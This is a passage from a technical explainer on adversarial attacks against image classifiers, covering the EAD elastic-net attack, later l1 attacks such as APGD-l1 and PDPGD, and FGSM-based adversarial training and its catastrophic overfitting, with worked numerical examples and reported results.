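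The best c differs from image to image, so EAD finds it by binary search. The version in the Torchattacks library starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failed run. After the first success, each run uses the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the four-pixel example, the smallest c that brings the image to the boundary is 2/11 ≈ 0.182. Nine runs would use 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156 and 0.184.

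On this linear classifier, any c above 0.182 gives the same solution because the loss is flat beyond the boundary. On a deep network, a large c makes the first steps greedy, so they lower the loss as quickly as possible with almost no constraint on the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best over all c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

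To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searches over v, which can take any value. This *change of variables* removes the box constraint, so a standard optimiser can run the search. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Afterwards they rounded the pixels to 8-bit values and, where rounding undid the attack, changed one pixel at a time until it worked again.

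The Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack penalises each change by the amount it exceeds a limit τ, and lowers τ by 10% each time all changes are below it. Penalising the ℓ∞ norm directly works poorly because the norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduces that change while another grows, then switches between the two. For random targets on ImageNet, the largest change averaged 0.006, about one and a half grey levels.

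The ℓ2 attack succeeded on every image in the 2016 tests. With the easiest target for each image, its average perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks.

### Adding an ℓ1 penalty

EAD keeps the logit-margin loss, κ and the search over c, and adds one term:

minimise c · L(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ in [0,1]^d.

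With β = 0 this is the Carlini–Wagner problem. Statisticians call the sum of an ℓ1 and a squared ℓ2 penalty an *elastic net* and commonly use it to choose a few relevant variables out of many.

The squared ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties affect small changes differently. The squared ℓ2 term adds δᵢ² to the objective when pixel i changes by δᵢ, so the penalty is almost zero for a small change and rises faster as the change grows. This discourages large changes but gives no reason to leave a pixel unchanged. The ℓ1 term adds β for every unit of change, including the first, so a pixel is worth changing only if that lowers the loss by more than β per unit.

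On a linear classifier the solution can be written down. As long as the score stays above −κ and the pixels stay inside the box, the best change to pixel i is

δᵢ = −sign(wᵢ) · max(c|wᵢ| − β, 0) / 2.

A pixel changes only if c|wᵢ| is greater than β. With c = β = 2/7, the values of c|wᵢ| in the four-pixel example are 8/7, 4/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Subtracting 2/7 and halving gives 3/7, 1/7, 0 and 0, so

δ = (−0.429, 0.143, 0, 0).

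This lowers the score by 4 × 3/7 + 2 × 1/7 = 2, which brings it exactly to the boundary. The third and fourth pixels do not change because the gain from changing them equals the ℓ1 penalty.

The table shows how the solution moves as β grows, with c at the smallest value that reaches the boundary.

| β | c | Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | (−0.364, 0.182, −0.091, −0.091) | 0.727 | 0.426 | 0.364 |
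| 2/7 | 0.286 | (−0.429, 0.143, 0, 0) | 0.571 | 0.452 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row is the pure ℓ2 solution, which DeepFool also finds, and the last is the pure ℓ1 solution. All four pixels change when β is below 2/7, only two change from 2/7 up to 1, and only the first changes from 1 onwards. As β increases, the ℓ1 size of the perturbation falls while its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes rise.

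### Shrinkage-thresholding

Plain gradient descent handles the ℓ1 term badly. The slope of β|δᵢ| is β on one side of zero and −β on the other, however small δᵢ is, so with a step size α the penalty moves the pixel by αβ in every iteration. If αβ is 0.001 and a pixel has a leftover change of 0.0003, the next step takes it to −0.0007, and the one after that takes it back to 0.0003. The change keeps alternating between these values and never becomes exactly zero, so nearly every pixel ends up slightly altered. Gradient descent also converges slowly. Matyasko and Chau (2021), who introduced the later attack *PDPGD*, note that on convex problems the error of this kind of descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, compared with 1/T for methods that treat the ℓ1 term separately.

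EAD uses such a method, the *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA). It takes the gradient of only the smooth part of the objective, g = c·L + ‖δ‖₂², and deals with the ℓ1 term in a step of its own:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step of size α on g.
2. Compare each pixel with its original value. If the difference is no larger than a threshold, restore the original value exactly. Otherwise, move the pixel toward its original value by the threshold.
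3. Clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

For each pixel, steps 2 and 3 together find the valid value that best balances closeness to the result of step 1 against the ℓ1 penalty. Clipping last still gives the exact solution because the penalty and the limits both apply to each pixel separately.

In the four-pixel example with c = β = 2/7, the gradient of g at the original image is c·w = (1.143, −0.571, 0.286, 0.286). A step of size α = 0.5 gives changes of (−0.571, 0.286, −0.143, −0.143). The correct threshold is αβ = 0.143, and shrinking each change toward zero by this amount gives the exact solution, (−0.429, 0.143, 0, 0). One iteration is enough here because the score is linear and a step of 0.5 matches the curvature of the squared ℓ2 term, whereas a deep network needs many small steps.

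EAD speeds up ISTA with momentum, in a version called FISTA. The attack takes its gradient at a point y that lies ahead of the current image x, in the direction of the last move:

y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + (k / (k + 3)) · (x_{k+1} − x_k).

The factor starts at 0 and approaches 1, so momentum builds up over the run. The point y may lie outside the box, but only the clipped images x are possible results.

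An EAD run produces many adversarial images, and there are two rules for choosing among them. The *elastic-net rule* keeps the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the *ℓ1 rule* keeps the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁. At the default β of 0.001, the elastic-net rule is almost an ℓ2 rule. A typical MNIST perturbation from the 2017 tests has an ℓ1 norm of 17.4 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.0, so the ℓ1 term is about 0.017 and the squared ℓ2 term is about 4.

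### The threshold and the true ℓ1 weight

The standard form of ISTA shrinks by αβ, the step size times the penalty weight. Chen and colleagues instead shrink by β, both in their algorithm and in their proof that it solves the elastic-net problem. Shrinking by β is correct only if α = 1, but they started with α = 0.01 and reduced it during the run. Torchattacks and another re-implementation, in a package hosted by Gemfury, follow the published formula.

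A changed pixel stops changing when the gradient step moves it away from its original value by exactly as much as the shrinkage moves it back. Because the shrinkage threshold is β, this happens when the gradient of g has absolute value β/α. The iteration therefore solves an elastic-net problem with an ℓ1 weight of β/α instead of β. At the defaults, β = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the effective weight starts at 0.1, a hundred times the nominal weight.

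The four-pixel example shows the effect at α = 0.5. Shrinking by 2/7 instead of 1/7 leaves (−0.286, 0, 0, 0), the solution for an ℓ1 weight of 4/7, and further iterations do not change it. Its score is 0.857, so the label has not changed, and the search would raise c. At c ≈ 0.371 the attack would reach the boundary with (−0.457, 0.086, 0, 0), which is closer to the pure ℓ1 solution than the intended solution.

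The ℓ1 weight also rises during the attack, because α shrinks while the threshold stays fixed. In Torchattacks, the step size after k of K iterations is 0.01 × √(1 − k/K). With the default of 100 iterations, the weight rises from 0.1 in the first iteration to 1 in the last. Lowering the learning rate to make the search more accurate also makes the perturbation sparser, even if β is unchanged.

The adversarial examples that EAD finds are still valid despite this, because the attack checks the label and measures the distances directly. But it changes how to read β, and it casts doubt on a comparison Chen and colleagues used to justify the algorithm. They minimized the same objective using Carlini and Wagner's change of variables with Adam, and found that the results barely responded to β. On MNIST with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average ℓ1 size from 22.5 to 22.3 with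 the change of variables, and from 22.6 to 13.6 with EAD. They concluded that the change of variables is ineffective for ℓ1 problems.

The difference in weights explains much of this gap. At a true weight of 0.01, the ℓ1 term for a typical MNIST perturbation is about 0.2 and the squared ℓ2 term about 4, so even a perfect optimiser would gain little by reducing the ℓ1 size. On CIFAR-10, where the two terms are closer in size, the change of variables did reduce the ℓ1 size, from 13.6 to 11.5. The two methods also give roughly the same ℓ1 size when their nominal weights differ by a factor of 100. For the easiest target on MNIST, it was 12.98 with the change of variables at β = 0.01 and 12.79 with EAD at β = 0.0001. Shrinkage still has the advantage that it returns small changes exactly to zero, but the experiment does not show how much this helps.

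### The 2017 experiments

Chen and colleagues attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose architectures Carlini and Wagner had also used, and they attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet. They selected 1,000 correctly classified images from each of the two smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet. They ran EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 iterations at each of nine values of c, with β = 0.001 for EAD.

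The EAD paper compares EAD with a targeted FGSM and its iterated form, BIM with 10 steps, trying many values of ε and keeping the smallest that worked for each image. It also tests ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions, which step along the gradient itself, scaled to the chosen size. With the search over ε, the iterated attacks used 10,000 gradient computations per image, slightly more than EAD's 9,000.

The table gives the average ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes, in that order, of the successful perturbations for a random target class.

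| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 22.5 / 1.97 / 0.51 | 13.6 / 0.39 / 0.044 | 232 / 0.71 / 0.030 |
| BIM (ℓ∞) | 71.4 / 3.47 / 0.23 | 33.3 / 0.68 / 0.018 | 864 / 2.08 / 0.010 |
| Iterated ℓ1 version | 32.9 / 2.61 / 0.59 | 17.5 / 0.50 / 0.055 | 526 / 1.61 / 0.054 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 8.2 / 0.50 / 0.097 | 69 / 1.56 / 0.238 |
| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 14.1 / 2.21 / 0.77 | 6.1 / 0.61 / 0.170 | 41 / 1.60 / 0.293 |

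All of these attacks reached the target every time, except the iterated ℓ1 version, which succeeded in 77% of ImageNet attempts. Single-step FGSM reached the target in 42.5% of attempts on MNIST, 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet. EAD also succeeded against defensively distilled networks at every temperature tested.

Of the attacks in the table, EAD made the smallest perturbations in ℓ1, the Carlini–Wagner attack in ℓ2 and BIM in ℓ∞. With the ℓ1 rule, EAD's perturbations were 37% smaller in ℓ1 than the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet, but they were larger in the other norms. On ImageNet, their ℓ2 size was more than double that of the Carlini–Wagner attack's, and the largest change to any value was about 75 grey levels, compared with about 8. Chen and colleagues describe the altered photographs as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but did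 not test this with people.

The comparison with the iterated ℓ1 version is less informative. Chen and colleagues report that EAD with the elastic-net rule made changes with an ℓ1 size 47%, 53% and 87% smaller on the three datasets. But the baseline steps along the gradient, which is the best direction for ℓ2 whatever norm is used to scale the step. The best step for ℓ1 changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, as in the first section. The baseline therefore spread its changes over many pixels, which explains a large part of EAD's lead.

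Raising β reduced the ℓ1 size only up to a point. On MNIST with the elastic-net rule, it fell from 22.6 at β = 0 to 17.4 at 0.001 and 13.6 at 0.01, but only to 13.4 at 0.05. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 rule, it was lowest at β = 0.005, averaging 5.2, and rose to 6.6 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute this to excessive shrinking. This is plausible because, at β = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a pixel leaves its original value in the first iteration only if the gradient of g there exceeds 5.

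Chen et al. also retrained the MNIST network with adversarial examples added to its training data. From each of 1,000 training images, they made nine examples with EAD, one per wrong label, and another nine with the Carlini–Wagner attack, giving 9,000 examples per attack. EAD still succeeded every time against the retrained networks. With the ℓ1 rule, the average ℓ1 size of its perturbations rose from 14.1 to 17.0 after training on EAD examples, 15.5 after training on Carlini–Wagner examples and 16.8 after training on both. The examples were made against a fixed network and did not change during training, so this was a weaker defence than making new ones against the current weights.

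IBM's *EAD Attack*, the repository with the original code, suggests saving time by fixing c at a large value and running the attack once instead of nine times. The resulting perturbations are larger.

### Transfer to a distilled network

Chen and colleagues repeated Carlini and Wagner's transfer test from an ordinary MNIST network to one distilled at T = 100, varying κ from 0 to 60. The table shows how often the distilled network gave the target label. EAD used the elastic-net rule.

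| κ | Carlini–Wagner, random target | EAD, random target | Carlini–Wagner, hardest target | EAD, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 0.5% | 87.0% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

BIM and its ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions, which have no κ, transferred in less than 2% of attempts with random targets. EAD's best transfer rate was 11 percentage points higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. But at κ = 50, the perturbations in EAD's successful examples had an average ℓ2 size of 5.8, nearly three times as large as in the ordinary attack.

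Chen and colleagues attribute the better transfer to shrinkage, which removes small changes and so makes the attack more robust. But EAD's lead may come partly from still finding examples that reach the required margin on the first network at values of κ where the Carlini–Wagner attack fails. In the table, for random targets, EAD transferred somewhat less often than the Carlini–Wagner attack at values of κ from 15 to 30, and it pulled clearly ahead only where the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate levelled off and began to fall. Chen and colleagues note that an optimiser may fail to reach the margin when κ is very large, which leaves no example to transfer. Separating the two causes would require counting only the images on which both attacks reached the margin.

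The result nevertheless gave EAD a reputation for transfer, and researchers soon turned it on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Later ℓ1 attacks: APGD-ℓ1

EAD is slow because it repeats the whole optimisation for each value of c. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD avoid this, but early ℓ1 versions of PGD were weak. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) traced part of the weakness to how these versions combined the ℓ1 limit with the limits on pixel values. After each gradient step, the attacks projected the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the pixels. Clipping reduces the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, so part of the budget goes unused.

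Suppose that in the four-pixel example the ℓ1 limit is 0.8 and a step has produced the changes (−1.2, 0.4, 0, 0). Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their sizes total 0.8. Here that amount is 0.4, which gives (−0.8, 0, 0, 0). But the first pixel started at 0.6, so it can fall by only 0.6. Clipping leaves (−0.6, 0, 0, 0), with a quarter of the limit unused and a score of −0.4.

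APGD-ℓ1 projects onto the ball and the box together. If rᵢ is the room pixel i has in the direction of its change uᵢ, the projected change has size

max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ)),

with one λ for all pixels, chosen so that the sizes add up to the limit. If the clipped changes already fit within the limit, λ is 0. In the example λ is 0.2 and the result is (−0.6, 0.2, 0, 0), which spends the full 0.8 and lowers the score to −0.8. The operation is the same shrinking and clipping as in EAD, except that the budget determines the threshold. Croce and Hein showed that sorting the pixels makes it possible to find λ in time proportional to d log d, the same as for the ℓ1 ball alone.

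The box constraint also changes the best direction for a step. Under an ℓ1 limit alone, the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. When the box also applies, the best step moves that coordinate as far as the box allows, then the coordinate with the next-largest gradient, and so on until it reaches the ℓ1 limit. For an image with uniformly random pixel values and an ℓ1 limit of ε, Croce and Hein calculated that this step changes more than 2ε coordinates on average over the usual range of limits. At ε = 12, a common limit for CIFAR-10, that is more than 24 of the 3,072 coordinates.

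Changing so few coordinates per step would make progress slow, so APGD-ℓ1 starts with many and gradually reduces the number. Each step moves the k coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts. At first, k is a fifth of all coordinates. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets k to two-thirds of the number of coordinates changed in the best image so far. If k has hardly fallen, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it restores the full step size, ε, and restarts from the best image. Because good points are easier to find in a larger ball, the stronger variant uses a limit of 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations and 2ε for the next 30%, projecting onto the smaller set each time the limit shrinks.

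Croce and Hein tested this variant at ε = 12 on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all trained to resist some kind of perturbation. On every network, robust accuracy was lower under 100 iterations of the variant than under 900 iterations of EAD, by 0.6 to 12 percentage points.

### Later ℓ1 attacks: PDPGD

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) also addresses the minimum-norm problem, but adjusts the relative weight of perturbation size and loss during a single run. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to lower the weighted sum of its size and the loss. The other sets the weights, putting more on the loss while the image still has its original label and more on the size once the label is wrong. The search therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, as DDN's does, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

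PDPGD updates the perturbation as EAD does, with a gradient step on the loss followed by shrinkage, but its threshold is the step size times the current ℓ1 weight, so the step size no longer distorts the balance between the loss and the ℓ1 penalty. PDPGD also handles other norms by replacing the shrinkage rule. The ℓ0 rule sets changes below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest at full size, whereas the ℓ1 rule shrinks every change that it doesn't set to zero.

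Matyasko and Chau compared EAD with PDPGD on 1,000 images per dataset, running EAD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with nine values of c and 10,000 iterations for each. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, EAD's perturbations had an average ℓ1 size of 2.90, compared with 2.67 for PDPGD with 10 random restarts and 2.58 with 100. Averaged over three CIFAR-10 networks, EAD took about four and a half hours, while PDPGD took 22 minutes with 10 restarts and a little over three hours with 100. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a single PDPGD run was about eight times as fast as EAD but somewhat weaker, leaving an average robust accuracy of 38.2% compared with 36.1% for EAD. With 10 restarts, PDPGD lowered this to 35.2% in about two-thirds of EAD's time.

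## What happens when networks are trained on FGSM examples

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights, each with its correct label. FGSM made this practical because it needs only one gradient step per example. However, the resulting networks often resisted FGSM but few other attacks. Researchers did not get single-step training to hold up against much stronger attacks until 2020, and even then the robustness could suddenly disappear during training.

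### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss within a permitted distance of each image. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the problem as

minimise over θ: Σ max J(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, summed over all training images,

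where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training on its results. FGSM gives an approximate answer to the inner problem in one step. Each update then takes two backward passes, one for the pixels and one for the weights, so training costs about twice as much as usual. PGD with N steps needs N + 1 backward passes.

On a two-class linear classifier, where FGSM is exact, the loss that adversarial training minimises for an image of class 1 is, clipping aside,

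ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − f(x))).

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that here the term is subtracted from the score before the loss is computed, so it has little effect once the score is high enough. In the four-pixel example, where the score is 2 and ε = 0.1, the term is 0.8 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.26. If the score were 10, the term would raise the loss by less than 0.0001, while weight decay would add the same amount in both cases.

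### Two early experiments with opposite results

To train deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each original image with the loss on its FGSM version, and computed new perturbations at every update. This adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

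Networks trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained network. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, it still gave its labels a high probability, 81.4% on average. It was tested with FGSM, the same attack used in its training, so a stronger attack with the same ε could have produced a much higher error.

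A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM examples made networks worse. They fine-tuned four trained networks, continuing the training for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at half the learning rate. They used only perturbed images, and the same ones in every epoch. The table gives the error on unaltered test images after fine-tuning.

| Network | Original images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
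|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning on FGSM examples reduced the average distance to the decision boundary in some cases, while fine-tuning on DeepFool examples increased it by 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the FGSM perturbations were too large, so that some could turn one digit into another and the network would learn from a wrong label. To test this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before fine-tuning, and the larger perturbations produced less robust networks.

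That supports their explanation, but the two experiments are still not comparable. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed in original images and kept updating the adversarial examples, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the set-ups differ significantly. The gains from DeepFool examples are also uncertain, because the team measured them with DeepFool itself, and part of the measured gains could be an increase in DeepFool's error.

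In a further run on Network in Network, measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the benefit of training on FGSM examples. It also did not show a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which measuring with DeepFool showed.

### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet and got a suspiciously good result. Their Inception v3 network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs but 88.7% of photographs altered by an FGSM step of 8 grey levels.

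They called this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, and its single step is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise. In the four-pixel example, it changes every image of class 1 by ε · (−1, 1, −1, −1) and every image of class 2 by the opposite. A more flexible classifier that detected these two patterns could read the correct label from the perturbation. The 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, but at most 79 in 10,000, which was too few to notice.

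The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a single-step attack that moves toward the least likely class and does not use the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered photographs and 73.4% after a step of 8 grey levels. But the repeated version of the same attack reduced accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training. Training on repeated-step examples did not help either, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting repeated-step attacks might require much larger networks.

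### Gradient masking and PGD training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why success against one step need not carry over to several. Training on FGSM examples only requires a low loss at the point FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere near the image, which is the aim. It can also reach what they called a degenerate minimum, where

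J(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max J(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

as *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the condition. This is gradient masking, as in defensive distillation, except that here the gradient misleads the attack instead of vanishing.

Label leaking alone cannot explain this. Tramèr and colleagues found that even undefended networks easily classified FGSM examples made on adversarially trained ones. The perturbations had therefore become less harmful, so the adversarially trained networks had not just learned to recognise harmful ones. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did early in training, but far less later on.

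Tramèr and colleagues proposed also training on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained could not weaken the attack. Mądry and colleagues objected that PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way when the attacker knows their weights. They used PGD for the inner maximisation, and the resulting networks resisted multi-step attacks.

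PGD training became the standard defence, but it was slow. When Wong and colleagues reran the original CIFAR-10 code, which uses seven attack steps per update, training took almost 83 hours.

### Fast training and its collapse

Wong and colleagues returned to single-step training but started each perturbation at a random point in the ε-box. They then took one FGSM step of 1.25ε and clipped the result to the box. They also shortened training by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 after six minutes of training.

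The table compares several versions of this training at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12.2 |
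| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, accuracy under attack was similar, at 88.8% for FGSM training and 89.9% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD training with the same time-saving methods scored 4.6 percentage points higher but took more than five times as long.

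The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*. Training goes well for many epochs, and then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network would have seemed much more robust to anyone who tested it only with FGSM.

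A one-pixel example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose FGSM moves the pixel by s grey levels, up to 8, and the score for the correct class is f(s) = 1 − s + (5/32)s². The label is correct when f(s) is positive.

| s (grey levels) | Score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | 1 | 0.31 | correct |
| 2 | −0.375 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.97 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.625 | 0.43 | correct |
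| 8 (FGSM example) | 3 | 0.05 | correct |

The loss rises at s = 0, so FGSM steps the full 8 grey levels in this direction and lands beyond the peak. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2 and then to 4, where the loss is falling, so it reverses. It stays between 2 and 4, where the network misclassifies the image. FGSM training uses only the point in the last row, where the loss is even lower than on the original image, so there is almost no error left to correct.

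Real networks show a similar pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes. Kurakin and colleagues saw a related problem in 2016. Networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so the team drew a random ε for each training image.

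### Gradient alignment

Because FGSM relies on the input gradient staying the same throughout the ε-box, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient's direction varies there. Their *gradient alignment* is the average of

cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y)),

where η is uniform random noise in the ε-box. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On the four-pixel classifier the alignment is exactly 1, because every input gradient is a multiple of w with the same sign. On the one-pixel curve it is 0.4, because the gradient changes sign at s = 3.2 and points the other way in 30% of the box. In the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch as the collapse occurred.

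The collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that the random start helps by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the box, instead of only at its corners. When they moved every PGD training example to a corner, robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

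With a step of 10/255, a random-start perturbation has about the same average ℓ2 size as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with the 7/255 step and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start therefore only raises the ε at which training collapses. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse up to ε = 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

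Their remedy, *GradAlign*, adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255. But lowering the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

### Causes and remedies since 2025

Pan (2026) examines why training does not correct the collapse once it starts, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

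Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the whole line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, and because the loss was almost flat in this direction, gradient descent did not move the weights back. This is consistent with the one-pixel curve, where the loss at the FGSM point does not reveal the peak.

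*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a chosen answer whenever it sees a planted pattern, called a trigger. On this view, the FGSM perturbation has become a trigger. This idea resembles label leaking and would explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. But the one-pixel curve produces the same effect without a trigger, so high FGSM accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

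Some remedies change the attack used in training. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradient before the FGSM step with the one after it. Training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so the comparison adds little computation. In one run, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

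Their method, SORA, uses a similar comparison to limit the step size. With g the gradient before the step and g′ the one after it, the largest step is

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v)), where v is a running average of sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁.

If the loss is linear, v is 1 and SORA sets the largest step, α*, to its maximum of 2ε. On the one-pixel curve, a single comparison gives v = −0.26 and an α* of about 4 grey levels, close to the peak that FGSM steps past. SORA then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*.

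*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with an ℓp step that adapts to the gradient, without adding random noise. This takes only 2% more computation than FGSM training.

Pan's method instead resets the network to its averaged weights if accuracy under PGD on held-out images, checked after each epoch, has dropped more than 8 points below its best value. In one run, this threshold led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and final robust accuracy was 7.9%.

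The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combines the reset with two penalties on the difference between the logits of the original and perturbed images. With the penalties but no reset, training collapsed in half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

### Single-step and multi-step training in 2026

Single-step training now matches PGD training at ε = 8/255 on the usual small-image datasets, in a third to a half of the time. The best evidence is *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than 20 methods trained with the same architectures and settings. All the methods in the table use weight averaging, and for each run the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. This is why plain FGSM training does not score zero. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack and includes Pan's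 later results. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods that add penalties or change the training attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 0.6 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 0.5 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 0.7 |
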